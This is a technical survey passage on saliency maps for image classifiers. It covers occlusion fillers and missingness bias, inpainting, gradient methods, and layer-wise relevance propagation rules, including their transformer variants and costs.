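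Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, object to inpainting. They argue that an image that looks natural to a person may still lie outside the training distribution, and that inpainting replaces features with other features instead of removing them. They keep the simple fillers and give every altered image an "inlier score", which is 1 if a separate detector finds the image at least as typical as the original, 0 if it is no more typical than an entirely covered image, and in between otherwise. They multiply the classifier's probability by this score to reduce the weight of confident outputs on atypical images. The map then depends on the detector, which can also be wrong.

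### Missingness bias

A filler can push the classifier towards particular classes whatever the photograph shows. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call this missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out 16-by-16 patches in 10,000 ImageNet photographs and classified the results with a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. When a random half of each image was removed, the predictions concentrated on a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a photograph covered in black squares somewhat resembles.

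The order of removal made little difference. The network's predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least salient patches first, and once a quarter of the image was missing, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Filling the removed patches with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results close to those for black. Blurring reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The bias also appeared when the researchers removed superpixels instead of square patches.

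This matters most for methods that remove many regions at once. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight filler colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. For any two colours, the lists agreed hardly more than random lists would. Agarwal and Nguyen had earlier found a similar bias in 100,000 greyed-out images produced by LIME. The classifier gave about 20.5% of them one of three labels, "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). With inpainted samples, the labels were spread almost evenly. A single 10-by-10 patch covers only 0.2% of a 224-by-224 image, so these figures probably overstate the bias in an ordinary occlusion or PDA map. The 53-by-53 square, which covers 5.6%, is a better guide to the effect one patch can have.

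A vision transformer divides an image into patches, called tokens, and processes them as a set, so an analyst can leave some out instead of replacing their pixels. The remaining tokens keep their position information. When Jain and colleagues left out tokens in a small vision transformer, the prediction often stayed the same even with large parts of the image missing, and when it changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Blacking out pixels in the same transformer caused more bias than dropping tokens, but less than blacking out pixels in the ResNet.

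Convolutional networks need a complete grid of pixels, so they cannot skip patches. Retraining the ResNet with half of its patches blacked out reduced the bias considerably, but it also produced a different network. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) instead proposes applying a linear correction to the network's logits, which takes less computation than retraining and leaves the network unchanged. The correction mitigated the bias in the paper's experiments, which is why the paper calls the bias superficial. It also warns that some kinds of model may be harder to correct, and that nobody yet knows how the bias varies with architecture and dataset.

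### Replacing simple fillers with a generator

*Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same marginalisation formula as PDA. PDA scores one patch at a time, whereas the paper's method, FIDO, searches for a small set of pixels that keeps the classifier confident when a filler replaces everything else. FIDO gives each pixel a probability of being kept and adjusts these probabilities over 300 rounds of random masks, which takes about a minute per image. The final probabilities form the map.

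They kept the search fixed and tried six fillers with a ResNet on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. "Local" is the average of the surrounding pixels. The last two fillers, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and the same DeepFill inpainter that Agarwal and Nguyen used, are learned.

| Filler | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
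| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| VAE | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| DeepFill | 57.0% | −0.021 |

Lower values are better in both columns. Localisation error is the share of images in which a box drawn around the map's important pixels does not match a hand-drawn box around the object. For the saliency metric, the analyst crops the image to the map's box, enlarges the crop and runs the classifier again. The score is low when the box is small and the classifier still recognises the object.

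DeepFill came last on localisation but first on the saliency metric. Chang and colleagues argue that localisation is a poor test here, because a map of the few pixels that suffice for the classification need not fill a box around the whole object. That is a fair point, and the saliency metric does at least use the classifier's output, but it favours compact maps, and FIDO searches for compact maps. In another test, they replaced pixels in order of importance and counted how many it took to lower the classifier's score. The DeepFill maps needed the fewest, but DeepFill also supplied the replacement pixels. The results for the local-average and VAE maps are more persuasive, because they also beat the maps made with simple fillers but did not have that advantage.

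Agarwal and Nguyen ran a cleaner comparison for occlusion because they changed only the filler and kept the method the same. They used 2,000 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes, with a separate ResNet-50 and DeepFill model for each dataset. They tested a sliding 29-by-29 square, LIME, and MP2, which enlarges a blurred region until the probability of the class falls to chance.

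| Method | Localisation error, simple filler | Localisation error, inpainted | Deletion score, simple filler | Deletion score, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square (grey) | 41.9% | 38.95% | 0.1996 | 0.1769 |
| LIME (grey) | 28.05% | 26.55% | 0.1355 | 0.1171 |
| MP2 (blur) | 24.4% | 24.03% | 0.1530 | 0.1311 |

The deletion score tracks the probability of the class as the analyst sets the highest-ranked pixels to zero, and a lower score means the probability falls faster. Inpainting helped slightly in every row. Drawing a box around the whole photograph gives a localisation error of about 39%, so the inpainted sliding square located objects no better than a map with no information. Inpainting helped more on the scenes, where it lowered the grey square's deletion score from 0.2560, which was worse than the 0.2151 of a random map, to 0.1944.

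Neither measure can establish whether the maps became more faithful, because localisation measures plausibility and the deletion test itself replaces pixels with grey, which biases its results.

They also checked whether the filler had removed the evidence. They cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs, filled the holes in four ways and ran another classifier, Inception-v3, on the results. It correctly named 92.3% of the birds in the intact photographs, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise. Inpainting gave a lower figure than blurring and grey, the two most common fillers, but noise, the least natural of the four, gave the lowest. The classifier may fail to recognise a bird because the bird has gone or because the noise has disrupted the rest of the image, and a falling probability doesn't distinguish between these causes.

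The clearest benefit of inpainting was more stable maps. LIME fits its scores to a random batch of altered images, and with grey fillers its maps changed noticeably from batch to batch. For one photograph of a kuvasz, a white dog, almost every greyed-out version received a probability near zero whichever parts were missing, so LIME had little variation to fit. The inpainted versions often kept a high probability unless the dog's eye was removed, and the maps consistently marked the eye. Inpainted maps were more consistent on average, though grey fillers did better for many birds and medium-sized objects.

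### Photorealistic edits

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have made replacements far more realistic since those experiments. Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, used one called Stable Diffusion to examine a detector, which marks where objects are, rather than a classifier. The detector finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. They used the 44 test images in which its confidence score was high enough.

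Replacing the seals with ice or water eliminated all detections in 36 of the 44 images. Pasting the original seals into 15 new settings, including offices and cities, produced 660 images, and detections disappeared in only 42 of them (6.4%). Together these results are good evidence that the detector relies more on the seals than on the scenery. The two tests complement each other, since removing the seals could not rule out that the detector also depends on ice.

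Replacing seals with boats was less successful. The generator produced a believable boat in only 20 of 44 attempts, and the detector labelled ten of those boats as seals. The detector may really confuse boats with seals, but the researchers also found two similar-looking replacements, one of which went undetected while the other scored 0.45. A single sample from a realistic generator can therefore be as misleading as a single grey square, which is a reason to average over several samples, as PDA does. Cost makes averaging difficult, and the researchers recommend using such edits only selectively.

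*Inpainting Insights* (2026) uses LaMa, a newer inpainter, in LIME and adds a setting that enlarges the area to be filled. Without the enlargement, if a superpixel's boundary runs slightly inside the object, a rim of the object remains, and a good inpainter may extend it into the filled area.

### When the inpainter restores the object

That problem becomes more serious as inpainters improve. If a classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "Samoyed" and relies only on the dog's face, a grey square over the face might lower the probability to 0.1, which gives the face a weight of evidence of 6.3 bits. An inpainter that uses the visible white body and ears might generate another Samoyed face in nine samples out of ten, leaving the probability at 0.9, and something else in the tenth, lowering it to 0.1. The average probability is then 0.82, and the weight of evidence falls to 1.0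 bit. It would be zero if all ten samples showed a Samoyed face.

The classifier is the same in each case and uses only the face. The score has fallen because the inpainter can reconstruct the face from the body, which this classifier does not use. A better inpainter worsens the ambiguity in low PDA scores noted earlier.

Published experiments show signs of this effect. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey square over part of a freight car cut the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. The probability fell less when DeepFill completed the car instead. They attribute the smaller drop to the more realistic image, but DeepFill had also restored the evidence for the class, and we cannot tell from the probability alone which explanation is right. Chang and colleagues dropped pixels at random from 1,000 images and found that the two learned fillers restored the probability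 of the correct class better than the others. They count this as a strength, since random gaps should not destroy the information about the object. But when a method removes one small patch at a time, restoring that information can lower the patch's score to near zero even if the patch covers part of the object.

*Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) raises the related objection that generative fillers over-regularise explanations. It proposes filling with knockoffs, synthetic variables that imitate the statistical relations among the original ones without carrying extra information about the outcome. Chang and colleagues, by contrast, consider it an advantage that a generator steers maps towards natural images.

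The size of the removed region largely determines which error is more likely. An inpainter can restore a car from what surrounds a small hole, but when the hole covers a whole seal, mostly ice is left to work from. Removing complete objects or enlarged superpixels therefore reduces restoration but makes the map coarser. An analyst can also fill the same regions once with grey and once with an inpainter. If both fills lower the prediction, the drop is less likely to be an artefact of one filler. If only the grey fill does, the filled images usually show whether the inpainter restored the object or the region held only background and the grey square itself lowered the prediction.

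## Maps computed by a backward pass: gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation

Gradient methods and LRP need no imputer because they use the values inside the network instead of altering the image. A forward pass computes a score from the image, layer by layer, and a backward pass goes from that score back through the same layers to the pixels. Software for training networks already uses backward passes to compute derivatives, so a gradient map takes only a few lines of code. LRP replaces the derivatives with its own rules for dividing the score among the pixels.

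### Gradient saliency and gradient times input

Let $x_i$ be the value of one pixel in one colour channel and $S(x)$ the score of the class, usually its logit. Gradient saliency is the absolute value of the derivative:

$$R_i = \left|\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The derivative is the slope of the score at the actual image. If the slope for a pixel is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Removing the pixel changes its value much more, and the slope may be quite different at the new value.

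A classifier can also be sensitive to changes in parts of an image that contain no evidence for the class. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) discuss a photograph of a scooter in which the empty street had large derivatives. Adding motorbike-like shapes to the street would raise the "scooter" score, although the empty street is not evidence of a scooter.

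*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference between derivatives and contributions with two investments. Someone puts \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, and the capital after ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, or \$115,000. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that an extra dollar would grow most in the second investment. The contributions, \$105,000 and \$10,000, show that most of the capital came from the first. Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives local attribution and the contributions global attribution, and they think people usually want global attribution from an explanation.

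In this linear example, each contribution is the derivative multiplied by the input. The same product defines a second kind of map, gradient times input:

$$R_i = x_i \,\frac{\partial S(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient by the image, was originally proposed to make maps sharper. Ancona and colleagues point out that some of this sharpness may come from the image itself.

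### The sign of a derivative

Suppose a black nose helps a classifier recognise a dog. Brightening a pixel in the nose lowers the "dog" score, so the derivative there is negative even though the nose is evidence for the class. A white patch that helped would have positive derivatives. The sign shows which way the score moves when a pixel gets brighter. Whether the pixel is evidence for or against the class also depends on its current brightness.

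Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, so it can get the sign right. If the average colour is subtracted from images before they enter the network, dark pixels have negative values. A dark nose pixel with a value of −0.5 and a derivative of −3 then scores +1.5. But if the network took values from 0 for black to 1 for white, a black pixel would score zero however much the classifier relied on it. Gradient times input therefore has an implicit reference value of zero, which matters as much as the choice of filler in occlusion.

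For the log-odds of the logistic regression discussed earlier, the methods can be compared exactly. Gradient saliency scores a pixel by the size of its coefficient, and gradient times input multiplies the coefficient by the pixel's value. PDA subtracts the value expected from the pixel's neighbours before multiplying. A bright pixel in a bright sky can therefore score highly with gradient times input and close to zero with PDA.

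### SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

In deep networks, the gradient can change abruptly between almost identical images, an effect called gradient shattering. In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues ran VGG-16 on consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster from frame to frame than the score did, which makes a map based on a single gradient noisy.

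SmoothGrad averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the image, each with different random noise $\varepsilon^{(k)}$ added:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial S\big(x+\varepsilon^{(k)}\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

SmoothGrad measures the average slope over a small neighbourhood of the image instead of the slope at one point. The analyst has to choose how much noise to add to each copy of the image. Too little leaves the gradient's own noise in the map, while too much may make the network treat the copies quite differently from the original.

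Integrated gradients averages along a path. It starts from a reference image $\bar{x}$, often all zeros, and moves every pixel towards its actual value at the same time:

$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar{x} + t(x-\bar{x})\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The scores add up to $S(x) - S(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. In practice, the analyst replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, so the total only approximates this difference. A pixel that matches the reference image scores zero.

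Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, weights each channel of that layer by its average gradient and adds the weighted channels into one coarse map. It normally sets negative values to zero, so the map shows only support for the class.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Most image networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Consider a network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

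$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad S = h_1 - h_2$$

For the input (2, 1), $h_1$ is 3, $h_2$ is 1 and the output is 2. When both inputs are positive, the output equals $x_2$ plus the smaller of the two inputs. Here the smaller input is $x_2$, so changing $x_1$ slightly has no effect. The gradient is (0, 2), and gradient times input is also (0, 2), because $x_2$ is 1.

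Removing an input by setting it to zero gives different scores. Without $x_1$, the network receives (0, 1) and the output falls from 2 to 1. Without $x_2$, it receives (2, 0) and the output falls to 0. The removal scores are therefore (1, 2), which add up to more than the output of 2 because part of the output depends on both inputs and is lost when either is removed.

Ancona and colleagues give a formula that connects the two results. Setting one input to zero changes the score by

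$$S(x) - S(x_{[x_i=0]}) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x_{[x_i = t x_i]}\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

where the square brackets mean that only input $i$ changes. Removal is thus the input multiplied by its average derivative on the way from zero to its actual value. As $x_1$ grows from 0 to 1, the derivative is 1. From 1 to 2, it is 0. The average is ½, which multiplied by 2 gives the removal score of 1. The ordinary gradient uses only the end of this journey, where the derivative is 0.

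Integrated gradients does not recover the missing score here. Its path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) keeps $x_1$ at twice $x_2$, so the gradient stays at (0, 2) throughout and the result is again (0, 2). Samek and colleagues show that the same happens in any ReLU network without biases (constants added at each neuron) when the path starts at zero, so they averaged over several starting points in their experiments.

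SmoothGrad changes the result slightly. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to each input, about 8% of the copies have $x_1$ smaller than $x_2$, and their gradient is (1, 1). The average gradient is then about (0.08, 1.92).

### Conservation and the rules of LRP

In LRP, each neuron's share of the score is its relevance, and the total should stay the same in every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i^{(\text{lower layer})} = \sum_j R_j^{(\text{upper layer})} = S(x)$$

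Conservation alone does not determine the shares. Let $a_i$ be the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ above. Its contribution to neuron $j$ is $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions to $j$ plus its bias. The basic rule divides relevance in proportion to contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

In the small network, neuron $h_1$ contributes 3 to the output of 2 and $h_2$ contributes −1, so their relevances are 3 and −1. Neuron $h_1$ received 2 from $x_1$ and 1 from $x_2$, so it passes relevance of 2 back to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Neuron $h_2$ received 2 from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$, which add up to 1. Dividing its relevance of −1 in proportion to these contributions gives −2 to $x_1$ and +1 to $x_2$. The totals are 0 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, the same as gradient times input.

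Each bias also receives a share of the relevance. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, note that Bach and colleagues treated each bias as an extra neuron, so its share still counts towards the total. The pixel scores alone therefore do not add up to the output.

The basic rule produces large scores with opposite signs when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel, and these appear on the map as speckle. For example, if a neuron receives 10 and −9.9, the sum is 0.1, and dividing each contribution by it gives shares of 100 and −99. The other common rules limit this effect in different ways.

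**The epsilon rule** adds a small number to the denominator, with the same sign as $z_j$:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

This prevents division by zero. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the shares in the example become 50 and −49.5, and half of the relevance disappears. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based methods, describes this loss as absorbing relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory. Where contributions agree and $z_j$ is large, the same $\varepsilon$ has hardly any effect.

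**The gamma rule** strengthens positive weights before working out the shares:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\,(w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'}\,(w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)}\,R_j$$

Here $w^+$ is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, and the sum in the denominator includes the bias. With $\gamma = 0.25$, the contributions of 10 and −9.9 count as 12.5 and −9.9, and the shares shrink to 4.8 and −3.8. Negative evidence still counts but has less influence. Samek and colleagues recommend this rule for the lower convolutional layers, where noise is the main problem, and the basic or epsilon rule for other layers.

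**The alpha-beta rule** divides positive and negative contributions separately:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^+} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}^-}\right) R_j$$

Setting $\alpha - \beta = 1$ conserves the total relevance. Samek and colleagues (2016) favour $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, which gave sharp maps that could still show evidence against the class. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, only positive contributions receive relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition gives a theoretical justification for this positive-only rule. It approximates each neuron by a linear function and divides relevance according to that function's terms.

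In the small network, the positive-only rule sends all of the output's relevance to $h_1$, because $h_2$ contributed negatively. The rule then divides $h_1$'s relevance of 2 between the inputs in the ratio 2 to 1, so they score 4/3 and 2/3. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the formula is undefined at $h_1$, because $h_1$ has no negative contributions and the negative term becomes zero divided by zero. The table uses the convention that such a neuron divides its relevance in proportion to its positive contributions.

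| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Basic LRP | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma = 0.25$ | 0.61 | 1.39 | 2 |
| Gamma rule, $\gamma = 1$ | 1.07 | 0.93 | 2 |
| Positive-only rule | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta rule, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ | −1.33 | 3.33 | 2 |
| Removal by zero | 1 | 2 | 3 |

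The scores in every LRP result sum to the output of 2, but the results differ in which input ranks first and in whether $x_1$ counts for or against the output. Raising $\gamma$ moves the scores from the basic result towards the positive-only one, and the ranking reverses somewhere between $\gamma = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 1$. Removal ranks $x_2$ first, as the basic rule does, but gives $x_1$ a positive score, which the basic rule does not. An LRP map is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the rules used to produce it.

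The list of rules used for a layer-wise relevance propagation map can be long, because analysts usually use different rules in different layers. For one experiment on VGG-16 in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) used the basic rule in the top layers and the gamma rule in the convolutional layers, with $\gamma$ falling from 1.0 to 0.01 towards the output. They used a special rule for pixels in the first layer and another for the pooling layers, which merge neighbouring activations.

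### Why basic LRP equals gradient times input

The match between the basic rule and gradient times input holds in every network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs. Ancona and colleagues prove it, building on two earlier proofs from 2016. The argument starts by writing each neuron's relevance as its activation multiplied by some factor, $R_j = a_j c_j$. The basic rule then becomes

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,a_j c_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,c_j$$

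In LRP, the factor for neuron $i$ is $c_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,(a_j/z_j)\,c_j$. The chain rule for derivatives has the same form, with the slope of the activation function in place of the ratio $a_j/z_j$. For a ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when $z_j$ is positive, because the output then equals the input, and both 0 when $z_j$ is negative. The factor at the output neuron is 1, which is also the derivative of the output with respect to itself. Every factor further down therefore equals the gradient, and the relevance of a pixel is its value multiplied by its gradient.

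*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) confirms in a different way that the two methods produce the same maps. The result also holds for the epsilon rule if $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore.

With other activation functions, the ratio of output to input can differ greatly from the slope. The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to 0.5. At $z = 0.01$, its slope is about 0.25, but the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP did not produce meaningful maps for sigmoid networks, and they suspect that such large ratios concentrate the scores on a few pixels.

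In ReLU networks, LRP therefore differs from gradient times input only through its other rules. Samek and colleagues show that the gamma rule amounts to a smoothed chain rule with a bias towards positive values. It suppresses the noise of shattered gradients in one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs many. However, increasing $\gamma$ moves the map further from the network's actual derivatives and closer to the positive-only rule.

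In *What Pixels Are Enough?*, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) group LRP with gradient methods as a measure of how sensitive the output is to small changes. They distinguish sensitivity from sufficiency because a pixel can have a large derivative even if the rest of the image contains the same information. The grouping fits basic LRP in a ReLU network, where each score is a derivative multiplied by a pixel value. It fits the positive-only rule less well, since that rule gave a score of 4/3 to an input whose derivative was zero.

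### Rules that lose the difference between classes

The most serious objection to LRP concerns the positive-only rule and closely related rules. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) argue that maps made with these rules barely depend on the network's last layers, which choose the class.

Each layer of a positive-only backward pass multiplies the relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares. Multiplying many such matrices together mixes the relevance until the result hardly depends on where it started. For example, suppose a network has a left and a right neuron in each layer, and every neuron passes 70% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 30% to the one on the other side. The explanation for "cat" starts with all its relevance on the left, and the explanation for "dog" starts with all of it on the right.

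| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" (left, right) | Relevance for "dog" (left, right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.42, 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.505, 0.495 | 0.495, 0.505 |

After five layers, the two explanations are almost the same. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-1 matrix, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The class can then change only the overall scale of the map, and normalising the colours removes that difference.

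Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passed 170% straight down and −70% to the other side, the total would still be 100%, but the difference between the two explanations would grow by a factor of 2.4 per layer. After five layers, "cat" would have relevance of about 40 on the left and −39 on the right. The explanations for the two classes stay different, but the map consists of large numbers that nearly cancel, a problem the positive-only rule avoids.

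Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-16 and ResNet-50, comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class. The similarity was very close to 1 (identical) for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. In one photograph, the positive-only maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically indistinguishable.

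They also started the backward pass from pairs of random vectors and measured how closely each pair aligned as the pass moved toward the input. The setting $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ also converged, even though it has some negative shares. Much larger values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ avoided convergence but gave noisy maps. The basic rule did not converge. Ordinary gradients, Grad-CAM and occlusion don't converge either, since none of them changes the backward pass in this way.

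Using the basic rule in the top layers and the alpha-beta rule below them helped only partly. In VGG-16, the top layers could then strengthen or weaken whole areas of the map but could not change which details stood out within an area. In ResNet-50, the problem remained across the whole image. The tests did not include the gamma rule, and the theorem does not cover it because it keeps some negative shares at any finite $\gamma$.

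Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why few people had noticed this flaw. Most test photographs contain one object, so a map that marks the most striking object looks right for the correct class. Analysts also rarely ask for a map of a wrong class. The flaw may do little harm in some uses, they add, such as detecting signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where simple local features are informative and there is little evidence against the disease.

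Binder and colleagues, several of whom helped to develop LRP, replied to a related criticism, that LRP maps change too little when random numbers replace the weights of the upper layers. They argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure, because the upper layers cannot make a patch of grass relevant if the lower layers do not respond to it. Strong activations from the lower layers also tend to dominate the output whatever the weights above them. They add that a map of pure noise would do well in such a test, and that several versions of LRP predicted the effects of occlusion better than gradients did.

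The reply is convincing about how much change to expect from random weights. It explains less about the cat and the dog, because Sixt and colleagues left the network intact in that test. The lower layers can explain why both maps leave the grass blank, but a map that is the same for both classes cannot show why the network scores them differently. An analyst can check for this problem by making a second map for a rival class. If the two maps hardly differ, they show what the network responds to in general rather than what led it to this class.

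### LRP for vision transformers

The original rules assume layers that multiply activations by fixed weights. A vision transformer also contains attention layers, in which each token collects information from the others. The layer computes three matrices from the tokens, called queries $Q$, keys $K$ and values $V$, and combines them:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

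Here $d$ is the length of each key. Each row of $A$ holds one token's weights over all the tokens, and $O$ contains the resulting weighted sums. The weights in $A$ depend on the image, so the layer multiplies one image-dependent quantity by another.

Gradient times input overcounts when a neuron multiplies its inputs together. If a neuron multiplies 3 by 4 to get 12, the derivative with respect to the first input is 4, so that input scores 4 × 3 = 12. The second input also scores 12, so the scores add up to 24, twice the output.

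Normalisation layers cause the opposite error. They divide the activations by their own spread, so doubling all the inputs leaves the output almost unchanged. Gradient times input therefore sums to nearly zero across such a layer, and almost all of the relevance is lost. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention heads and normalisation as the main reasons gradient explanations of transformers are unreliable. According to Achtibat and colleagues, that paper's remedy was to treat the attention weights and the normalising divisor as constants during the backward pass. This stabilises the map but leaves out how the network computed its attention weights.

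AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, sends relevance through the attention weights as well. Its rules are as follows.

- **Products.** The two factors share the relevance equally, so 3 and 4 receive 6 each. This is also their Shapley value when zero stands for a missing factor.
- **Softmax.** If $x_i$ is an input, $s_i$ the matching output and $R'_i$ that output's relevance, the input receives $R_i = x_i\,(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j)$. The rule treats part of the relevance as belonging to a bias, because a softmax with all inputs at zero still produces equal positive weights.
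- **Normalisation.** The layer passes relevance through unchanged, as if the divisor were a constant.
- **Linear layers.** These use the epsilon rule in language models and the gamma rule in vision transformers, whose gradients are much noisier.

For images, the choice of rule for linear layers seems to matter most. On a standard vision transformer, replacing the epsilon rule with the gamma rule raised the older method's faithfulness score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP's attention rules raised it only slightly further, to 6.19. Achtibat and colleagues list the need to adjust $\gamma$ as a limitation. An analyst who adjusts $\gamma$ until the map scores well on a removal test has fitted the map to that test.

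AttnLRP still omits the position of each patch. A transformer has no built-in information about where a patch lies, so many models add a position vector to the patch's content vector. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods ignore the position vector's share of the relevance, which breaks conservation. They divide each entry's relevance between the two vectors in proportion to their contributions. If an entry of 4 is the sum of 3 from the content and 1 from the position, and its relevance is 8, the content receives 6 and the position 2. They derive separate rules for transformers that build position into the attention layers.

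Their maps cover more of each object, such as the whole body of a snake or a bird. They also did better than AttnLRP when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, but slightly worse in half of the comparisons where they removed the most relevant patches first. Two features of the method make the maps harder to interpret. A learned position vector is the same for every photograph, so its relevance does not belong to anything visible in the patch. The final map adds up only positive scores, so it does not conserve the output, although the propagation rules do.

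*What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) introduces BiCAM, another recent method that keeps negative scores. It combines attention weights, values and gradients from the last two-thirds of a transformer's layers. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, its map for "tusker" is positive on the elephant and negative on the zebra, and its map for "zebra" is the reverse. A map that depends this clearly on the class avoids the failure that Sixt and colleagues found. Su and Luo caution that a negative score means that a tiny change in that direction would lower the class score, not that removing the zebra would raise the "tusker" score.

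Newer versions of LRP remain close to gradient methods. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies AttnLRP to forecasting models and computes it as the input multiplied by a modified gradient, with small changes to the backward pass at attention, normalisation and nonlinear layers. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) introduces DynamicLRP, which is meant to remove the need to adapt LRP to each architecture. It works on the graph of operations that PyTorch and similar software record for computing derivatives, and passes relevance through an operation once all the relevance from later operations has arrived. This could make LRP much easier to apply to new models, although someone still has to choose a sensible rule for each type of operation.

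### Access and cost

Occlusion and PDA need only the classifier's outputs, so they work on a commercial model behind an online service or on a model that has no derivatives. Gradient methods need a differentiable model and access to its gradients. LRP needs the most, because it requires access to every layer and a suitable propagation rule for each.

| Method | What the analyst needs | Work for one map |
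|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency, gradient times input | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and activations of a late layer | One forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass per noisy copy |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients and a reference image | One forward and one backward pass per step |
| LRP | All layers and a rule for each | One forward and one modified backward pass |
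| Occlusion | Outputs and a filler | One forward pass per position |
| PDA | Outputs and a sampler | 462,250 forward passes with the usual settings |

In their 2020 review, Samek and colleagues timed three of these methods on a graphics processor. For VGG-16, LRP produced 204 maps a second, integrated gradients 5.8 and occlusion 2.4. For ResNet-50, the figures were 189, 8.7 and 4.0. Their version of integrated gradients took five steps from each of five starting points, or 25 evaluations per map. LRP took about three times as long as a single forward pass, which makes it practical to explain every image in a large dataset.

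Backward passes use more memory because the software has to keep each layer's activations until the pass returns to that layer. Achtibat and colleagues describe a standard remedy called checkpointing, which stores only some activations and recomputes the rest with a second forward pass. Occlusion has no such requirement, since each run is independent.

Because a backward pass is so fast, an analyst can also map the second and third most likely classes, try several values of $\gamma$, or repeat the map on slightly altered images to see whether it is stable. Methods that search for a sufficient set of pixels are far slower. The method Trędowicz and colleagues propose takes 2,000 rounds of optimisation for each image, so a single map takes longer than a series of checks with LRP.

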